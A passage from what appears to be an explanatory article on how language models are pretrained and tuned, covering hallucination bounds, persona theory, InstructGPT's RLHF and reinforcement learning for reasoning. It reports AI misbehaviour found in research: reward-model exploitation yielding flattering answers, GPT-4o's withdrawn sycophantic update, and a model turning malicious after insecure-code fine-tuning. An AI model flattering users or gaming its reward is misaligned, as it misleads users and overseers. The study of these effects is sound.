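Developers normally use reinforcement learning only after pretraining. Since 2025, researchers have also tried it earlier. In one approach, the model writes reasoning before it predicts a token and receives a reward if the prediction matches the text. This lets the model use more computation on hard tokens, but training on each prediction requires much more computation.

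Liu and colleagues developed PretrainRL for a different problem, rare facts. The method first finds wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability. It then uses direct preference optimization to raise the probability of the right answer relative to those wrong ones, while continuing next-token prediction on the correct facts. Direct preference optimization learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so it is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense.

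The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

| Training after the base model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Preference training alone | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token prediction alone | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Combining preference training with next-token prediction gave the best results for all three models. Preference training alone made them worse, so here too the new objective helped when added to next-token prediction, not as a replacement for it. Liu and colleagues applied it to models that had already finished their main pretraining, so the results don't show what it would do if used from the start of pretraining.

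### What the strongest models use

Next-token prediction is still the dominant pretraining objective, as Zhang and colleagues note in the NITP paper. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 also measure how well their base models predict tokens. Neither company has published a full training recipe, so outsiders can't tell whether its best models also learn to predict several tokens at once or internal vectors. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest public example of a large model trained on both next-token prediction and another objective.

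The best-documented change to frontier models is in the training that follows pretraining, where developers began training models to reason in writing before they answer. A model can then write out intermediate steps that it has difficulty doing internally, such as the backward search in the path-finding task. It still generates this reasoning one token at a time.

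## Why does a pretrained model not simply do what its user asks?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and a helpful answer is only one way a request can continue. A base model may instead follow a question with more questions, copy the errors in its prompt, repeat a popular myth or invent a date.

A well-known example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced versions of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI gave the original GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The model produced four similar requests, the first about the theory of gravity and the last about evolution. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

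Continuing with more exercises was a reasonable guess, because on the web such a line might come from a list of exercises or from a forum where somebody answers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of pages containing the line are lists and 30% contain an answer. A perfect predictor would continue the list 70% of the time, and almost always if sampled at a low temperature.

Even tuned models can continue a request instead of answering it when the usual chat format is missing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The model wrote closing brackets and settings for a code notebook, as if the line were text stored in such a file.

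### Abilities that a model has but doesn't use

GPT-3 may have been able to explain the moon landing even though it didn't do so when asked. But it couldn't reliably multiply numbers of several digits, however the question was worded. When asked for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) based a definition of misalignment on this distinction. A model is capable of a task if a better prompt, a little fine-tuning or some other method that draws on existing abilities can get it to do the task. It is misaligned with its user if it produces something the user doesn't want even though it is capable of both producing what the user wants and recognizing that the user wants it. GPT-3 was probably misaligned in this sense in the moon-landing case. OpenAI's tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data that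 pretraining did, and OpenAI thought that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained on public code. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. The solutions were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many. Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

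We would expect this from a good predictor. A programmer who has made mistakes in three functions will probably make one in the fourth, and a larger model is better at picking up such patterns. The bugs may also have confused Codex because they were unfamiliar, but Chen and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much bigger drop in a different test, in which models had to finish half-written programs. Small changes to the given half reduced their success rate on one set of problems from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, which was lower than the 4–9% they achieved with no half-written code. The paper suggests that the models overlooked the changes and continued with the usual code. Overlooking bugs can't explain the Codex result, because the model would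 then have written equally good code after both kinds of example.

### Popular errors and prejudices

A good predictor also reproduces common mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is a likely continuation in the training text. It contains 817 questions written to provoke these answers, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis.

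The table compares the most truthful model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, with one person who had internet access and answered 250 of the questions. An answer such as "I don't know" counts as truthful but not informative.

| Answers | GPT-3 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

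Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

These scores don't measure how often GPT-3 made false statements in general. Lin and colleagues tried 437 of the questions on GPT-3 and kept only those that it didn't consistently answer correctly. Small models also gained from giving vague answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness couldn't help, and did better on trivia questions with the same wording but no popular misconception behind them. Both results support the idea that larger models had learned the misconceptions better. These results are from 2021. Lin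 and colleagues later added newer models, which did better but still scored far below the person.

The training objective passes on prejudices in the same way. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, the model gave a male word a higher probability than a female one. It also associated words such as "violent" and "terrorism" with Islam more than with other religions. Learning such associations may lower the loss if they are common in the training text, even if they are inaccurate or unfair.

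Later base models had similar biases. The CrowS-Pairs test pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version. In Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA models, GPT-3 and the largest LLaMA model both assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

How often a model produces toxic text depends heavily on the prompt. OpenAI found that its tuned models were less toxic than GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web, some of which are already offensive. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, harmful outputs were equally rare from GPT-3 and the tuned models.

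### Why a good predictor invents facts

Misconceptions in the training text can't explain every false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-trained base model will produce some plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors.

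Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, but the context makes clear that a date comes next. The best prediction gives each of the 365 days the same probability, for a loss of 5.9 nats. Giving 99% to one date would raise the expected loss to about 10.5 nats. So would giving 99% to "I don't know", because documents that begin "She was born on" continue with a date. Training therefore favours equal probabilities, and a date sampled from them is wrong 364 times out of 365.

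The general proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and the other half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement when its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues proved that:

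error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output above the cutoff and the share of real text above it. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so pretraining should make δ small.

The proof has three steps:

1. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing as to the errors on the test.
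2. If the model rejects true statements that make up a share r of real text, they add r/2 to the errors on the test. When δ is zero, the same share r of the model's own output lies below the cutoff.
3. Valid statements below the cutoff have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the cutoff is false.

For example, suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of a group and has no information about the others. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the cutoff is 1/364. For the people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies 20% of the true statements and none of the false ones, and since half the test statements are true, it gets 10% of the test wrong. The formula gives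 a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate, from the training data, how much a model hasn't learned. If 20 of the first 100 birds a visitor sees on an island are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

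The full result includes corrections for limited data. For N training examples of facts that follow no pattern, with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples, 364 wrong answers to each question and perfect calibration, the two corrections total about one percentage point, so a 20% share gives a minimum error rate of about 19%.

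This extends an earlier theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not account for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough, which might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucination. It then derives further lower bounds. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by varying how often facts appeared in training data, and the results largely matched the predicted relationship.

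The theorem explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as these appear many times in the training data. It doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since most publications appear on several web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a poor predictor of text. Post-training can move a model away from the probabilities that pretraining favours. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, but the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

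### Why tests reward guessing

Hallucinations persist after post-training partly because of how researchers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little.

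*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a simple remedy, in which four models each attempted 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld an answer when the two attempts disagreed. The figures for wrong answers in the table are calculated from two published scores, one with no penalty for errors and one with a one-point penalty.

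| Model | Correct, without check | Wrong, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also reduced every model's accuracy. A developer that chose models by accuracy would reject the check.

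Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, since at 75% the expected score is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. With the rule stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. With no penalty, the models used the second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four scored below zero when errors lost three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. Changing the scoring is therefore not enough unless the models also get better at judging when they are likely to be wrong.

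### A simulator of many authors

In 2022 the writer janus described a base model as a simulator of the people and characters in its training text, and Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in 2023. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what GPT-3 itself believes or wants. It can continue a politician's speech, a forum argument or a story about two rivals, and in each case the output reflects the goals and style of whoever is supposed to be writing or speaking.

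*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A model that infers a speaker's persona can better predict the rest of their text, which is also the reason for inference in the Bayesian theory of in-context learning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* treats it as a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas in this way.

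The hypothesis fits the Codex results well, since the model continued careless code with more careless code. It also fits TruthfulQA, because many people who write about broken mirrors mention bad luck. It explains invented birthdays less well. An author who writes "She was born on" usually knows the date. The model imitates the confident sentence, but simulating a knowledgeable author doesn't give it information that the network hasn't learned.

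### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, all at Anthropic, extend this view to finished assistants in their persona selection model. They claim that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also claim that post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it.

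Some of the best evidence comes from unexpected effects of fine-tuning. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also expressed a wish to harm people. The two have no obvious technical connection, but a person who secretly inserts security holes is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. This makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of the Assistant's character, since writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

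Other evidence comes from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, one internal feature strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, after only 0.22% of pretraining, the open model OLMo-3 had directions in its internal vectors that correspond to character traits. Most of these directions could still change the model's behaviour after post-training.

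A coin-flip experiment poses the clearest difficulty for the theory. Marks and colleagues wrote messages in which a user promises to assign a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. Each message stops just before the result, and the model continues it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, and the preference for the harmless task held across 50 variants. Its base model gave each result a probability of about one half.

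If the Assistant were only a character that speaks in its own turns, its preferences shouldn't affect how a coin lands in the user's turn. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same bias in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, so it isn't peculiar to Claude. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or post-training may give the network preferences of its own. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a tuned model is no longer purely a predictor of text.

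Marks and colleagues attribute some other behaviour unlike a human's, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a network failing to simulate a competent assistant. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any odd output could count as a failed simulation. They are also unsure how complete the theory is. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play in chess without any human examples, so a model with far more post-training might acquire goals that don't come from a persona.

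*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that, on this theory, an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values that nobody chose. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) argues that if post-training only refines an existing persona, researchers should be able to learn a good deal about an assistant by studying its base model.

### How far a prompt can go

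If a base model can imitate many characters, a prompt can get it to imitate a helpful one. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well. The user's request begins a fifteenth conversation. The model is still only predicting text, but the most likely continuation is now a helpful reply.

This solves much of the moon-landing problem, because the format makes clear that an answer comes next, but it doesn't bring out everything the model can do. When OpenAI added a prefix that put GPT-3 into an "instruction-following mode", human judges still significantly preferred the tuned models. In TruthfulQA, prompts had a large effect on GPT-3's truthfulness, but not on the share of answers that were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness mainly led GPT-3 to give noncommittal answers more often.

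Prompting is weakest when the model's most likely answer is wrong. On PopQA's questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B often had a correct answer among its candidates but did not select it. When Liu and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 10.9%.

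## What does further tuning change?

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions by training it on human demonstrations and then on human judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and the tuned models, called InstructGPT. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. Researchers still disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or mostly brings out those it already has.

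### How OpenAI tuned GPT-3

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write and judge answers. Tuning had three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers by ordinary next-token prediction. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but OpenAI made 16 passes because the extra training improved human ratings of the model's answers.

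In the second step, OpenAI built a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much labellers would like them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its output layer replaced, so that it produced a single score, r, instead of token probabilities. Its loss on a pair is:

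loss = −ln σ(r<sub>preferred</sub> − r<sub>other</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. The loss is again cross-entropy, applied to a choice between two answers instead of 50,257 tokens. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and processed them together, because treating them as separate examples made the model overfit.

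In tests, reward models predicted labellers' choices about 72% of the time. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to raise this quantity, averaged over many examples:

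r(prompt, answer) − β ln [p<sub>RL</sub>(answer | prompt) / p<sub>SFT</sub>(answer | prompt)] + γ ln p<sub>RL</sub>(pretraining text)

Here p<sub>RL</sub> is the probability under the model being trained, and p<sub>SFT</sub> is the probability under the fine-tuned model from the first step. The constants β and γ set the strength of the last two terms.

- The reward pushes the model towards answers that labellers would prefer.
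- The β term is a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Its average is β times the KL divergence between the two models. It discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.
- The γ term is next-token prediction on GPT-3's original kind of training data. It helps the model keep abilities that the labellers' prompts don't exercise.

### What the penalty does

Without the γ term, the best possible model has a simple form:

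p<sub>RL</sub>(answer | prompt) ∝ p<sub>SFT</sub>(answer | prompt) × exp(r / β)

Reinforcement learning therefore reweights the answers that the fine-tuned model could already give. The table applies the formula to three invented answers. The reward model wrongly gives the highest score to the one that is mostly praise for the user.

| Answer | Reward | Fine-tuned model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
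|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 50% | 61% | 66% | 45% | 0% |
| Wrong | 0 | 49% | 36% | 24% | 6% | 0% |
| Mostly praise | 3 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 49% | 100% |

A moderate penalty makes the correct answer more common. Tuning with a weak penalty trains the model to exploit the flaw in the reward model, and the correct answer becomes less common than before.

Reinforcement learning without the γ term lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. Adding the γ term reduced the losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the tuned model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and translation. Increasing β instead of adding the γ term lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

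### What improved and what didn't

Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

On tasks where the prompt supplies all the information the answer needs, such as summarizing an article, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions in areas where it had little tuning data. For example, it could write a story in French when asked, even though over 96% of its tuning data was in English. It sometimes replied in English instead.

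When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it produced about as many. When prompted to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on either of the two bias tests OpenAI used.

Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day.) The first tuning step took only 4.9. For OpenAI's customers, this small amount of training improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger.

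The kind of tuning data mattered too. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the collections contain mainly tasks a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

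### Whose intent did OpenAI measure?

Most of the prompts in the second and third steps came from OpenAI's customers, and the labellers had to infer what each customer wanted from the prompt alone.

Most labellers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, so the researchers' preferences also shaped the data. The customers weren't representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

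A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group, so the model probably had not learned only the first group's preferences. However, OpenAI recruited both groups through the same companies. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a specific group of people, not to human values in general.

Labellers were instructed to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, even if the request was potentially harmful, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

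### Does tuning add abilities or bring them out?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small number of examples should be enough for tuning.

In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023), Zhou et al. fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these pairs from online sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. People then compared the answers of the tuned model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

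| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3 tuned with RLHF) | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude (early 2023) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These percentages include ties, and the models differ in much more than their tuning. In a better-controlled comparison, people tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset, Alpaca. In further tests with a smaller model, varied prompts and better answers helped, while more examples of the same kind did not. As with InstructGPT, perplexity was a poor guide to answer quality, so Zhou and colleagues chose by hand when to stop training.

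Comparing probabilities before and after tuning gives more direct evidence. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts. At every token, they gave the base model the same context and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose ranking changed most were largely those expressing style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The ranking of words that stated the facts of an answer usually hadn't changed.

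The differences were largest near the start of an answer. This suggests that a good opening can produce much of the effect of tuning. Lin and colleagues tested the idea by giving base models a fixed prompt with as few as three carefully written sample answers. On their test, the base models given this prompt matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

However, the token comparison always gave the base model the tuned model's earlier words as context. The base model's predictions could match nearly every later token even if it would have written a very different answer on its own. A small number of changed tokens therefore doesn't mean that tuning had a small effect.

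People's preferences between chat answers are also a poor measure of how well a model handles difficult tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task examples worked far better on mathematical word problems and questions that need several steps, so learning an assistant's style was not enough. But 1,000 examples are too few to teach arithmetic from scratch, so the task examples may also have brought out something the model had learned in pretraining.

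*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to get a model to do a task well, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model. After pretraining, strong performance in mathematics, translation and instruction following was possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, post-training makes it easy to use abilities that were already within reach after pretraining. But an ability that takes gigabytes of extra information to reach is hardly one the base model "has" in the ordinary sense, so whether post-training adds new abilities depends partly on how much extra information one allows.

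### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The strongest case that further tuning can add new abilities comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained this way from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, so it gave the model no demonstrations of how to reason, and used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format.

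The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking a majority vote among the model's answers raised it to 86.7%.

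R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, with alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

A large rise in accuracy may mean only that the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, not that it can solve new ones. To distinguish these possibilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

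In the invented example below, reinforcement learning makes the model very reliable on problem A, but the model no longer solves problem B.

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't.

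Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was already likely to write text like them.

Distillation, in which a model learns by next-token prediction from reasoning that a stronger model has written, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model supplied solutions that the smaller one would rarely or never have found on its own.

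Reinforcement learning is still useful despite these results, because a user with a new problem usually can't pick out the one correct answer among 256. Yue and colleagues used small and medium-sized open models, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

### When reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts give it a 0.8% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training stalls for this reason, and that controlling the difficulty of problems during training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

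Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the effect of problem difficulty using a model whose training data they knew in full. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

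On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved success on the first attempt but not over 128 attempts, which matches the findings of Yue and colleagues. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised the success rate over 128 attempts on the longer problems. These included problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

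Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could achieve. When the problems used a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. With 1%, it succeeded even on the longest problems.

These experiments reconcile much of the earlier disagreement. Reinforcement learning mostly refines skills that pretraining covered well, but it can also help a model solve problems that were slightly too hard for it, provided it already has the basic skills. The experiments used a tiny model in an artificial setting, so the boundary between these two effects may be different for a frontier model.

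Some habits that reinforcement learning strengthens begin in pretraining. AMD's *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* (2025) summarizes research by the company Essential AI, which found that a 7-billion-parameter model could already reflect on and correct reasoning after 198 billion tokens of pretraining. The ability grew with more pretraining.

### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for which token choices make a trained model better. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version of it trained with reinforcement learning and compared the two models' top choices at each token. They sampled from the base model when the top choices matched and used the trained model's choice when they differed. The top choices differed at only about 4% of tokens.

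The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems with one attempt each.

| How the answer was written | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain. The single opening word "Alright" recovered about a third of it, probably because it begins the kind of text in which somebody works through a problem. Making the base model favour its most probable solutions more strongly gave no consistent gain on these problems, nor did inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules.

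The result supports both sides to some extent. The base model wrote 96% of the better solutions, so it already had most of the skill. But it didn't make the decisive choices by itself, and those choices changed what followed. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the changes in style that earlier studies found.

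Further tuning produces large gains in practice. Models such as GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same prediction loss but very different abilities, and Kaplan credits the reinforcement learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. The studies of small open models can't show how much of this ability is new, because the companies' training runs are far larger and mostly secret.

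### Side effects

Reinforcement learning rewards high scores instead of accurate probabilities, which is a likely reason why it left GPT-4 less well calibrated.

Outputs also become less varied. In the experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, sets of 16 answers had an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the trained model. This loss seems partly avoidable. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. But the mixture has to run both models at every token, so it is a research tool rather than a practical remedy. Randomness alone doesn't restore the variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

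Tuned models are also worse at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the base model matched human behaviour better in almost every pair. The differences were small on average, but they grew with each generation of Qwen models. Researchers simulating participants in an experiment may do better with a base model.

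Other side effects come from errors in the reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, which may have taught the reward model to favour hedging in general.

Flattery can arise in the same way, because people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

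Rewarding a model for checkable final answers avoids this problem, but it also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that also rewarding correct intermediate steps made this less common and the reasoning more accurate. They used artificial problems in which the correct solution to every step was known, which is rarely the case in real tasks.

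### Changing pretraining instead

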